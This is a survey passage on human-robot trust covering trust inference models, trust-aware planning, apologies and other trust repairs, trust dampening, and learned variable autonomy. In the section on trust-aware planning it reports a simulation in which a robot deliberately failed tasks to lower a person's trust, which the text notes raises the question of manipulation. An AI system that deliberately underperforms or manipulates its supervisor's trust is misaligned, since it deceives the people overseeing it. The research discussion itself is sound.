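The report would be worth displaying only if it led operators to take over more often where manual control is better and to keep relying on the robot where it isn't. That improvement would have to last through weeks of use, including false alarms, and operators would still need time to watch the rest of the mission. The trial would also need to include some reports that are wrong for realistic reasons, such as a barrier missing from the robot's map, with a safety crew ready to stop the robot. An operator who can see the barrier on camera should override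 a report of "very good", and the researchers would need to count how many do.

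## Estimating a person's trust and planning around it

A confidence dial shows the same number to a supervisor who relies on the convoy vehicle too much and to one who overrides it at every junction. A vehicle that could tell them apart could warn the first and reassure the second. To do so, it has to run a closed loop in which it observes what its supervisor does, infers how much she trusts it, predicts how each possible action would change her trust and her next decision, and picks the action with the best expected result. Her response becomes its next observation.

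*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes a robot that slowed down when it inferred that its supervisor's trust had fallen. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a conference paper from March 2018, presents a robot that planned its actions around its estimate of a person's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed wrote in 2018 that they knew of no work that let a machine observe users' responses to its assurances and adapt to them, "at least not in the trust cycle setting", but these two robots already made that claim doubtful. The claim holds if "assurance" means only a message, such as a confidence report, because neither robot adapted one. However, Israelsen and Ahmed's definition also covers behaviour that changes trust.

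Most research covers only part of the trust-management loop. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) sorts this research into three groups: inferring trust from behaviour, using the estimate to guide the robot, and calibrating or repairing trust.

### Inferring trust from moment to moment

In Xu's experiments, a supervisor watched the camera view from a simulated drone as it followed a boundary such as a highway or a coastline. She could take over the steering at any time with a gamepad. Xu and Dudek introduced the model that estimated her trust, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), in a 2015 paper. It treats trust as a number between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust) that the robot cannot observe directly.

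OPTIMo divides the mission into short windows, of three seconds in most of Xu's tests, and keeps a probability for each of 300 possible trust values. In each window, it first predicts how trust has moved:

$$\text{expected } t_k=t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1}).$$

Here $t_k$ is trust in window $k$, $p_k$ is the robot's performance (1 for good tracking, 0 for failure), and the three weights $\omega$ are specific to each supervisor. With one participant's weights, trust rose by 0.0064 in a window of good tracking, fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed, and fell by 0.0089 in each further window of failure.

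OPTIMo then corrects this prediction using what the supervisor did. It lowers the probability of any trust value that would make her behaviour unlikely. The evidence includes whether she took over, whether she pressed a button to report gaining or losing trust, and her occasional answers to a trust question. For the same participant, the probability of taking over was

$$P(\text{takes over})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)},\qquad x=131.2-157.1\,t_k-9887\,(t_k-t_{k-1})+83.84\,c_k,$$

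where $c_k$ is 1 if she had another reason to steer, such as switching the drone to a new target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose her trust is steady and OPTIMo assigns equal probability to trust values of 0.80 and 0.87. The formula gives her a 99.6% chance of taking over at 0.80 and a 0.4% chance at 0.87. If she takes over, the probability OPTIMo assigns to 0.80 rises above 99%. But if she was switching targets, she would have taken over at either value, so the takeover is no evidence about her trust.

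Xu fitted OPTIMo to each of 21 people using the first five of their ten recorded sessions, then predicted their trust ratings in the other five. Xu compared OPTIMo with other models, including a 1992 time-series model by Lee and Moray that predicts trust from the machine's current and previous performance and failures.

| Model | Average error (trust runs from 0 to 1) |
| --- | --- |
| OPTIMo, three-second windows | 0.16 |
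| OPTIMo, one window per session | 0.12 |
| Time-series model, separate weights for each person | 0.32 |
| Time-series model, same weights for everyone | 0.14 |

OPTIMo did much better than the older model when both had separate weights for each person. Pooling everyone's data made the older model slightly more accurate than OPTIMo with three-second windows, but the pooled version also used a performance measure that a robot in the field would usually lack. OPTIMo also had an advantage, because the button presses are reports of trust. If a supervisor never pressed the buttons, the robot would have to rely on her takeovers to estimate her trust.

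In a later experiment with 46 people, OPTIMo's error was 0.14, and for 73% of windows it correctly predicted whether the person took over. The 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people took over. If they did so in 27% of windows, a model that always predicted "no takeover" would be just as accurate.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines OPTIMo with the time-series approach and accounts for how well the human and robot perform together. This matters when the supervisor's own mistakes contribute to a failure, because she may blame the robot less.

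### Counting successes and failures

Xu's interface encouraged people to report changes in trust every five to ten seconds, which is a lot to ask of someone supervising a robot. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simpler model that needs only the robot's record of successes and failures and an occasional trust rating. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act as weighted counts of good and bad experiences. The predicted trust is its mean,

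$$\hat t=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $\beta$. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the person's attitude before she has seen the robot work.

Suppose a supervisor starts with counts of 6 and 4, so her predicted trust is 0.60, and that a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3. A success raises her trust to 7/11, or about 0.64, and a failure after that lowers it to 7/14, or 0.50. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the same two events would leave her trust at about 0.59. The model reproduces two findings from earlier experiments, that failures usually affect trust more than successes do and that trust becomes more stable with experience.

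If the robot succeeds at a constant rate $r$, predicted trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}.$$

With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and trust in one that succeeds 70% of the time settles at 0.44. In this model, trust settles at the robot's success rate only if successes and failures have equal weight. A trust rating of 0.75 is not a forecast that the robot will succeed 75% of the time, so it doesn't show that the first robot's supervisor is underestimating it.

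Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats in images and sometimes made mistakes, and participants rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated typical weights and starting counts from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

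The average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for the time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang had modified the other two models so that all three used only the drones' performance history. OPTIMo was designed to use takeovers as well, so the comparison cannot show which model would work better for a supervisor who can take the controls.

Both sets of comparisons also omit a very simple baseline, which is to repeat the person's last rating. Most participants' trust settled during Guo and Yang's 100 trials, so this baseline might have been quite accurate. The model benefits from recent ratings, as its error fell to 0.059 when people gave one every two trials and rose to 0.085 when they gave one every 25.

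Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" fluctuated widely in their trust, and "disbelievers" had constantly low trust. They sorted people by average trust and the model's prediction error, so "oscillator" partly means someone the model predicts badly. A trust estimate would be little use for the four people who almost always reported very low trust, since nothing the drones did in 100 trials changed it.

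The model also assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant. Suppose the supervisor who started at 6 and 4 sees 90 successes and 10 failures, which brings her predicted trust to 0.74. If the robot then develops a fault and fails five times in a row, her predicted trust falls only to 0.66, though a real supervisor might already have switched the robot off.

*TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots. In it, a supervisor who hears how much a colleague trusts a robot adjusts her own trust after comparing it with the colleague's. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully. If the supervisor and colleague both saw the same failure, a robot using such a model would have to avoid counting it twice.

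### Slowing down when trust falls

Xu used OPTIMo's trust estimates to change how a drone moved. When trust fell sharply, the drone slowed down and smoothed its steering until trust recovered. Xu expected the slowdown to prompt the supervisor to help, and the smoother steering to limit the effects of a blurry camera image.

The drone detected a fall in trust when its current estimate was below the highest one in the previous 15 seconds by more than a threshold. Xu set the threshold for each person by finding the largest fall during each of that person's takeovers in training and taking the median. The drone returned to normal when the gain in trust passed a similar threshold.

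Each of the 46 participants worked with three versions of the drone in random order. When trust fell, one version slowed to 80% of its normal speed, another slowed to 60%, and the third did not respond. The two responsive versions followed the boundaries better on average and needed fewer interventions, but no single measure differed significantly. Xu combined the measures into rankings, and the version that slowed to 80% ranked first for performance and workload (p = 0.061) and for perceived collaboration and trust (p = 0.003).

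Participants trusted the version that slowed to 60% less than the other two. They recognised that it was trying to cooperate, but its slowness frustrated them. A robot's response to falling trust can therefore reduce trust further, so designers have to test how strong that response should be.

The experiment doesn't show that estimating trust was necessary. A fairer comparison would have included a drone that slowed down whenever it lost sight of the boundary, without modeling the supervisor. That drone would also have slowed at many of the moments when trust was falling.

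### Planning with trust as a hidden state

Xu's drone reacts after trust has fallen, while a planner can account in advance for how an action will affect trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes at greater length the robot from the March 2018 conference paper, an arm that clears a table holding three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object herself. The team scores points for each outcome.

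| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot clears it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first analysed data from 222 online participants to learn how trust changes. Participants watched videos of the arm, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. Trust rose when the arm succeeded and fell when it failed. When people took the object themselves, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

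The next step was to model how trust affects the choice to intervene. If $b$ is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object, the model gives the probability that she lets it continue as

$$P(\text{lets it continue})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\,b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F\,]\big)},$$

where $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the points for success and failure. The belief $b$ depends on her trust. Suppose $b$ is 0.6 for every object. She lets the robot take the glass only 14% of the time, because the expected score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, but she lets it take a bottle 65% of the time. If $b$ rises to 0.9, these figures become 86% and 71%. Trust thus makes a large difference for the glass and a small one for the bottles.

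Finally, the researchers added trust to the state of a partially observable Markov decision process. The planner keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and updates it after every object. It can give up points now if doing so makes the person more likely to let it take a valuable object later. With a robot that always succeeded, the plan was to clear the bottles first to build the person's trust, and to leave the glass until last.

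Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and started with the glass. Teams scored significantly higher with the trust-aware plan, both among 201 people who watched videos online and among 20 who worked with the real arm. Online, people intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With the real arm, nobody intervened on the can, and people intervened 71% less often on the glass.

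Average trust did not differ significantly between the two plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, so people who let the myopic robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust from seeing it succeed. These gains offset the effect that other people's interventions had on average trust.

The experiments show that the order of the objects mattered and that the planner found a good one, but not how much the robot gained from estimating each person's trust. A robot that always started with the object that would matter least if dropped would also have begun with the bottles, but neither experiment tested such a robot. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and more trust was always better. A test of calibration would need some objects that the person should take herself.

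There is also little evidence that including trust improved the model of people's choices. The version with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37 (closer to zero is better), compared with −156.40 for a version in which beliefs stayed constant, but it had seven fitted parameters instead of three. By AIC, a common criterion for comparing models, the larger model is better only if the log-likelihood improves by more than one per extra parameter, which here means more than 4. It improved by 3.03.

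When the robot is likely to drop the glass, the planner benefits from estimating how much the person trusts the robot. In one simulation, the robot reached for the can first. If the person let it continue, it inferred that her trust was high and would have to fall before it reached for the glass. It then failed with the bottles on purpose to lower her trust, which raises the question of manipulation.

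Researchers have since applied similar planning to other problems. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes a planner that calibrates what the human and robot believe about each other's intentions and capabilities, and reports higher team performance and trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) adds formal task specifications. Its robot estimates trust from the incidents it meets, how well it handles them and whether the supervisor takes over. *When To Seek Help* (2024) applies trust-aware planning to a robot that must decide when to ask its supervisor for help.

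### Adapting what the robot shows

A robot can also respond to a person's trust by changing its display without changing the task. *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) varies a decision aid's transparency, meaning how much information it gives with a recommendation. More information can help a person decide whether to accept the recommendation, but it takes time to read. The planner models trust and workload as hidden states and adjusts transparency to its estimates of them. In experiments, this could improve team performance compared with an aid that never adapted.

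A trust estimate needs to account for workload because busy supervisors, like trusting ones, override the vehicle less often. Suppose the convoy vehicle proposes three doubtful routes in a row and its supervisor overrides none of them. When she has time, she overrides such routes 60% of the time if her trust is low and 20% if it is high. When she is busy, she overrides them 15% and 5% of the time. If the vehicle started with even odds and used the figures for when she has time, it would calculate an 89% probability that her trust is high. If she was actually busy, the probability should be only 58%.

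If the vehicle wrongly estimates that she trusts it too much, it might show her more warnings, which would give her more to read and even less time to override its routes. The vehicle therefore has to estimate her workload from something other than her overrides, such as how long she takes to respond.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, avoid much of this difficulty by looking for inappropriate reliance. Their method checks whether a person uses the automation when she would likely do better herself, or works by hand when the automation would likely do better. If so, it presents a cue that prompts her to reconsider.

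In the earlier drone example, the supervisor succeeds 65% of the time by hand, while the drone succeeds 50% of the time in wind and 90% in calm air. A cue would appear only if she used the drone in wind or flew by hand in calm air. This avoids much of the workload that a permanent display creates.

Okamura and Yamada tested the idea online with 116 people, who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. Participants chose between inspecting by hand and using the drone's automatic inspection, which varied in reliability with the weather. Simple cues significantly improved trust calibration when people were relying on the drone too much.

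In the field, the method needs good estimates of how well both the robot and the person will do. If the drone wrongly estimated its own chance of success in wind at 70%, it would show no cue to a supervisor who relied on it, and it would prompt one who had correctly chosen to fly by hand. The cue also cannot show why a supervisor made her choice. If she relies on the drone because she is too busy to fly by hand, telling her that she trusts it too much does not help.

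### Can one number describe trust?

OPTIMo, the Beta model, and the planner by Chen and colleagues each represent trust as one number. Suppose the convoy's supervisor trusts the vehicle to drive but doubts its estimate of the pursuer's position. If she overrides that estimate, a model with one number lowers its estimate of her trust in the whole vehicle. The vehicle might then drive more cautiously to regain her trust, which would not address her doubts about the pursuer's position and could give the pursuer more time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate values for different functions might be more accurate.

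Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity covers moral questions, such as whether a search robot should continue its task or help to evacuate a civilian. Xu's estimates exclude integrity by design, because participants had instructions to set aside any doubts about the robot's intentions and judge only its performance. Distrust may also need a separate measure. Israelsen and Ahmed cite McKnight and Chervany's view that distrust involves emotions such as wariness and fear, and so differs from low trust.

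A trust model with more components requires more data. With seven levels per component, going from one component to three raises the number of possible trust states from seven to 343. Each person in Chen and colleagues' task made only five decisions, which would reveal very little about which of the 343 states she was in.

A robot could keep separate Beta counts for its route planner and its sensors, which would add few parameters and match the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. The robot would still have to work out which of the two the supervisor blamed for a failure. If the convoy ran into the pursuer, she might blame the route, the sensor estimate or both. Asking her after the mission would be more reliable than guessing from her next override.

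### Does behaviour reveal trust?

Xu's data partly support using takeovers as evidence of trust. Across sessions, how often people took over was strongly related to the trust they reported, much more so than the drone's own record of its failures. But when participants flew the same scenarios a second time, their trust ratings changed significantly even though they took over about as often. A robot that estimated trust only from takeovers would have missed the change.

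A supervisor may also take over simply because it is part of the job. In the formula for Xu's participant, a fall in trust of only 0.004 in one window makes a takeover almost certain, even if trust was nearly complete before. OPTIMo predicts that the drone's first failure will lower trust by about three times that amount, so it also predicts that this person will take over as soon as the drone fails, because she has lost trust. But she might trust the drone as much as before and take over because she sees that it has lost the coastline.

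Other measures don't depend on the supervisor taking over. Webb and Hunt describe work that estimates trust from gaze, including how long people look at something and how wide their pupils are. This requires eye trackers, which a rescue team is unlikely to be wearing. Webb and Hunt also suggest measuring how closely a person's movements synchronise with the robot's, which a robot could estimate during a mission. The robot would have to allow for the surroundings, since two people who walk at its pace down a narrow corridor may trust it to very different degrees.

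For many purposes, the robot needs to estimate the supervisor's trust only to predict her next action. A model that predicts her overrides well can be useful even if its "trust" variable partly measures workload or habit. Whether the variable measures trust matters more when the robot has to choose how to respond to an override. A reassuring explanation may help a supervisor who doubts the robot, but it will only delay one who took over because the robot was visibly going the wrong way.

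### New people and new tasks

A model of one person's trust needs data from that person. Xu's method required about 20 minutes of interaction before it could estimate a new supervisor's trust. Guo and Yang needed only ten rated trials because they started from other people's data, but those people had used the same drones for the same task. Webb and Hunt point out that emergency teams may form at short notice with robots that some members have never used. They propose a trust survey before routine missions, but an improvised team may not have time for one.

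A robot may learn more about a new supervisor's trust from a few observations than from her age or profession. *When To Seek Help* describes earlier findings that characteristics such as demographics, expertise and personality influence trust in robots less than the robot and its environment do. In Xu's data, however, the ratings depended very strongly on who was answering. These findings are compatible because people can differ greatly in ways that demographic questions do not capture, including how they use a rating scale.

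Changing the task is harder. Chen and colleagues learned how trust responds to a dropped can or a cleared bottle, but those estimates don't directly show how it responds to a missed turn in a road network. Trust will probably still rise after success and fall after failure, but a planner also needs an estimate of how much, so that it can weigh, say, the effect of one more easy junction against the time the detour takes. Chen and colleagues list transfer to related tasks as future work.

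With a new supervisor or a new task, the robot should start from the average for earlier users and treat that estimate as very uncertain. Until it has seen enough of her decisions, it should show her the same accurate report it shows everyone. If it hides a warning because it wrongly infers that she is already cautious, she loses information she needed, while an unnecessary warning usually takes only a few seconds of her time.

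## Repairing, lowering and maintaining sufficient trust

Suppose a search drone hits a wall and its supervisor starts flying it by hand. If the crash was bad luck and the drone is still the better pilot, the team does worse because she took over. A trust repair is an action meant to restore trust after a failure like this, while trust dampening is meant to lower trust that exceeds what the robot merits. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) includes both in a theory of how trust develops over months or years of working together, but does not test the theory.

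They recommend repair after a mistake or unexpected behaviour, and dampening after a lucky success or a mistake that nobody noticed. For example, the convoy vehicle might misread a sensor, take the wrong road and happen to avoid the pursuer. If it did not report the error, the supervisor's trust would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, as it did after a success in the earlier Beta-model example. If it reported the error and she counted the trip as a failure, her trust would fall to 0.46.

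De Visser and colleagues also propose that two teammates accumulate "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows with each positive act and shrinks with each negative one. A pair with enough goodwill can withstand a failure that would badly damage a new relationship. The Beta model has a similar property, but relationship equity also grows through jokes and other social exchanges unrelated to the task. A supervisor could therefore forgive a likeable robot for a steering fault that she ought to take seriously.

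Under the theory, a robot should try to predict when it will disappoint its teammate. If it expects to fail, it can lower her expectations beforehand, and if it fails unexpectedly, it can try to repair her trust afterwards. But if it keeps predicting failures that don't happen, it will look worse than it is.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Most experiments on repair test short statements. After hitting the wall, the drone might use any of these:

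| Repair | Example | Intended effect | Accurate if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | "I'm sorry, I made a mistake" | She forgives the drone | The drone was at fault |
| Denial | "That wasn't my fault, the map was wrong" | She blames something else | The cause lay elsewhere |
| Explanation | "Dust on my camera hid the wall" | She understands the cause | The dust was the real cause |
| Promise | "I will stay two metres from walls" | She expects better next time | The drone can and will do it |

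Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repairs with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, a university news article (Hindi, 2025). Esterwood called the effect "not practically meaningful". A small effect is conventionally about 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who received a repair would report more trust than a random person who didn't 56% of the time, compared with 50% if repairs did nothing.

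An average over 22 experiments can hide repairs that work well in particular circumstances. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists several factors that might matter, including the timing of the repair, the severity and type of the failure, and how often the robot has failed before.

The evidence on when a robot should try to repair trust is contradictory. Webb and Hunt cite a review in which apologies worked better soon after the failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025), an article on explanations and trust recovery, cites a simulated evacuation in which more people followed the robot if it waited until the emergency to attempt a repair than if it did so straight after its mistake. The two findings may concern different effects, since an early apology may limit the immediate annoyance, while a later one reaches people just as they decide whether to follow.

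Denial is the riskiest of the four. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility did better than denials, and denial sometimes did worse than no attempt at repair. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed through lack of competence or lack of integrity. Still, denial can be the right response. If the supervisor typed in the wrong coordinates, an apology from the drone would hide her mistake from her, and she could make it again.

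*Robot Broken Promise?* reports an online study of a robot that repeatedly gave mismatched verbal and non-verbal information. When the robot promised to improve and then broke the promise, trust fell significantly compared with when it gave a general apology. A promise gives the supervisor something specific to check, so a robot should make one only if it has changed something that makes the same failure less likely.

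A robot's actions may repair trust better than its statements. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* found that compensation worked better than apology, denial, explanation or silence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested robots that responded to their errors with expressions and apologies. People felt much better about the robot's communication afterwards, but their belief in its competence recovered only partly. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing the robot correct the error. People also became less willing to give the robot work after as few as two errors.

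### Should trust recover if the fault remains?

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested all four statements with 240 participants whose robot co-worker kept making mistakes. None fully restored trust. *When Robots Say No* points out that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

People who stop accepting apologies from a robot that keeps failing may be reasoning well. Suppose a drone completes 80% of its tasks when it is in good condition and 40% when its motor is failing. The supervisor completes 65% by hand. Before the mission, there is a 10% chance that the motor is failing.

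The drone fails 60% of tasks with a bad motor and 20% with a good one, so one failure raises the chance of a bad motor from 10% to 25%. The drone's expected success rate is then 70%, and the supervisor should keep using it. A second failure raises the chance of a bad motor to 50% and lowers the expected success rate to 60%, so she should take over. If an apology persuades her to keep relying on the drone, it is useful after the first failure, but the same apology is harmful after the second.

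Experiments that treat higher trust as success cannot show whether the robot's later performance justifies that trust, so they need to record that performance too. If the robot's success rate stays at 40%, the repair that raises trust most also misleads people most, yet the usual measure would rate it best.

A repair is justified when it gives the supervisor a good reason to expect better performance. After the second failure, the drone could test its motor. Suppose the test catches 90% of bad motors and never fails a good one. A pass lowers the chance of a bad motor from 50% to 9% and raises the expected success rate to 76%. The drone's report that its motor passed is then a justified repair, and the supervisor should now use the drone again.

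Without such evidence, people may abandon a robot that has since improved. In UMSI's *Robot*, a university news release about the repeated-mistakes experiment, Esterwood warns that a robot may never get the chance to show it can do better. A supervisor could limit the risk by first giving a repaired drone an easy task, where another failure would do little harm.

If the drone can't fix a fault, it should explain which tasks the fault affects. For example, a drone with dust on its camera may be unsafe indoors but still fly safely outdoors. Explaining this lowers trust in its indoor flights and preserves trust in its outdoor ones, which a general apology can't do.

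Researchers have studied dampening trust less than repairing it. De Visser and colleagues list methods such as warning that conditions are difficult, admitting low confidence and asking for help. When the robots in the crater experiment reported "bad confidence", people took over more of the driving. These warnings may matter most at the start, because people often expect too much of a machine they haven't used before.

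### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt regard repair as only one part of managing trust, because trust can become insufficient without any failure. A supervisor may be happy to let a drone search an empty warehouse, but not if civilians walk in. Her trust in the drone hasn't changed, but the task now requires more of it. Webb and Hunt therefore propose trust satisficing, which means keeping trust at a level sufficient for the current task instead of maximizing it.

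Webb and Hunt's framework covers the whole mission. Before it starts, the team members fill in a trust questionnaire and learn how the robots make decisions and where they are likely to fail. Webb and Hunt call this training "trust priming". They also want the team to agree on a concept of operations, a written plan that specifies who controls what, when control should change hands and who is responsible for the result.

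During the mission, the robot estimates its teammates' trust from their behaviour, because questionnaires would be unwelcome in an emergency. Signs of falling trust include closer monitoring, more overrides and fewer delegated tasks. Each robot keeps one model of how much its teammates trust it and another of how much it should trust them. If its estimate of their trust falls too low for the task, the robot or a commander chooses a response.

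Afterwards, the team compares the trust estimates with people's behavior and their interview answers. It also simulates what might have happened if the robot had responded differently. The accuracy of these simulations depends on how well the team models the supervisor's reaction to a warning she never received.

Webb and Hunt give no formula for the required level of trust. For a single task, the supervisor's alternatives provide one. Let $G$ be the value of a success, $L$ the loss from a failure, and $M$ the value of doing the task by hand. If the robot's chance of success is $p$, she should delegate when

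$$pG-(1-p)L>M,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{M+L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose that in the empty warehouse, a success by the drone is worth 10 points, a failure loses 2, and searching by hand is worth 5. Using the drone is better than searching by hand only if its success rate is above 7/12, or about 58%. With civilians inside, a failure could injure someone, so it loses 90 points, and the drone needs a success rate above 95%.

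When a supervisor's trust doesn't suit the task, the team can respond in three ways. It can raise her trust, for example by showing her evidence that the drone works. It can lower her trust if she overestimates the drone. Or it can reduce how much trust the task requires by giving people more control.

The third response works because supervision limits the damage from a failure. Suppose the supervisor watches the drone near the civilians and catches 90% of its failures in time to limit the loss to 2 points each. The average loss from a failure falls from 90 to 10.8. If the effort of watching subtracts 1 point, the required success rate falls from 95% to 81%. A drone that succeeds 85% of the time is therefore good enough only with supervision.

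The benefit depends on how well she supervises. If she catches only half the failures, the required success rate is 93%, and the drone, at 85%, still falls short. Firefighters who each operate two robots may have trouble watching either closely, so giving the firefighters more control will sometimes help very little.

Webb and Hunt think people should keep control of some decisions however well the robot performs. One is whether to interrupt a search to help a civilian, because people are responsible for the values behind that choice. A robot's high success rate at searching buildings is no evidence that it will make this choice well.

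### Trust in a newly formed team

People who first meet at a fire have to cooperate without questionnaires or training. They rely on swift trust, which people extend before they have much evidence about each other. According to Webb and Hunt, swift trust draws on the situation, each person's general readiness to trust, surface cues, and information people bring from elsewhere. A firefighter might trust an unfamiliar rover because her fire service supplied it.

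In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) studied how swift trust develops when one person works with two mobile robots, with the aim of informing searches by firefighters who each operate several. Most earlier experiments paired one person with one robot. A person with two can stop using one without giving up on robots altogether. Webb and Hunt drew on the study in deciding which parts of their framework, such as eye tracking, an improvised team could do without.

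In a related experiment, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested whether movement reveals trust. Each of the 22 participants worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres, while an ultrasound system tracked everyone's movements. The rovers drove around the edge until the participant called one over to help with a simulated search. In one condition, the researchers interrupted communication with the rovers. Participants rated their trust before and after the mission.

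Changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements synchronized with those of the rover they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could use synchrony as an early sign that trust is falling, even if nobody has made an obvious mistake.

However, a sample of 22 people is too small to establish how strong the relationship is. If the sample correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.76. The interrupted communication could also have reduced trust and synchrony separately, because a rover that doesn't respond to a call annoys the caller and also fails to move with her.

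Interviews showed that closeness was also an unreliable sign of trust. Participants preferred a robot that stayed nearby, and they came to see it as part of the team if it did so for some time. But when communication failed, having an unresponsive robot nearby made them more frustrated. One participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

Webb and Hunt plan to use a more direct measure in future experiments, in which participants choose whether to delegate a subtask to the robot or do it themselves. This would show whether synchrony predicts the decisions that trust management is supposed to improve.

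### Learning when to hand over control

Variable autonomy, which lets control shift during a task, makes Webb and Hunt's third response possible. Their concept of operations sets the rules for these shifts in advance, but a designer can't foresee every situation, such as each door or road crossing. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) describes a robot that learns from people's responses how much control to hand over in each situation.

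The robot has four levels of autonomy:

- **No autonomy:** a person performs the action.
- **Verified autonomy:** the robot asks for approval before it acts.
- **Supervised autonomy:** the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- **Unsupervised autonomy:** the robot acts alone.

The planner is a Markov decision process that minimizes costs, including the cost of a person's time. For each situation, it chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. To do this, it has to predict what the person will do. If $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the robot's own action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the chances under verified and supervised autonomy are

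$$T_{\text{verified}}=P(\text{approve})\,T(s'\mid s,a)+P(\text{refuse})\,[s'=s],$$

$$T_{\text{supervised}}=P(\text{no override})\,T(s'\mid s,a)+P(\text{override})\,\tau(s'\mid s,a).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise, because a refusal leaves the robot where it was. The function $\tau$ gives the probability of each state the person might move the robot to after an override. The robot starts with rough guesses about how the person will respond and improves them each time she approves, refuses, overrides or lets it continue.

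Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. It costs a person 10 points to open the door for it. Asking for approval costs 3, and a refusal means that she has to open the door as well. Watching the robot costs 2, and an override costs 15 because she has to react in a hurry. If she accepts the robot's attempt with probability $q$, the expected costs are:

| Chance she accepts ($q$) | Person opens it | Robot asks first | Person watches | Cheapest |
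| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10 | 11 | 14 | Person opens it |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | 9.5 | Robot asks first |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 3.5 | Person watches |

Acting alone takes none of the person's time, so a robot that minimized only the time she spent would always act alone. Designers therefore restrict the levels of autonomy the robot may use in each situation. The limits can be strict where a failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians, and looser elsewhere. The robot must get a person's permission before trying a level outside these limits, a process Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

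They tested the method in simulation. A delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus, but it didn't know which doors it could open or which crossings had poor visibility. On repeated runs of one delivery, it used the four levels for these shares of its actions:

| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
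| After 25 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot first asked often, then worked under supervision, and finally acted alone except where it needed a person to do the job. By then, in almost every situation on its route, it chose the suitable level of autonomy that needed the least human help. This took about 275 responses from the simulated person, and about 375 when the start and destination varied. The person gave those responses while helping the robot, so training it added no separate work.

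In a second test, a simulated car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could ask for approval before entering. Once in the lane, it could no longer safely stop to wait for an answer, so the designers initially allowed only supervised driving or full human control there. The convoy vehicle would need similar rules for places where it can't safely stop.

Basich and colleagues prove that their robot eventually finds the best level in each situation if it keeps encountering the situation, the person responds consistently, and she would permit the steps that lead to that level. But the robot may not be able to see the reason for her responses. If it can push doors but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart, her correct approvals and refusals will look random to it, and it will settle on a cautious level for both.

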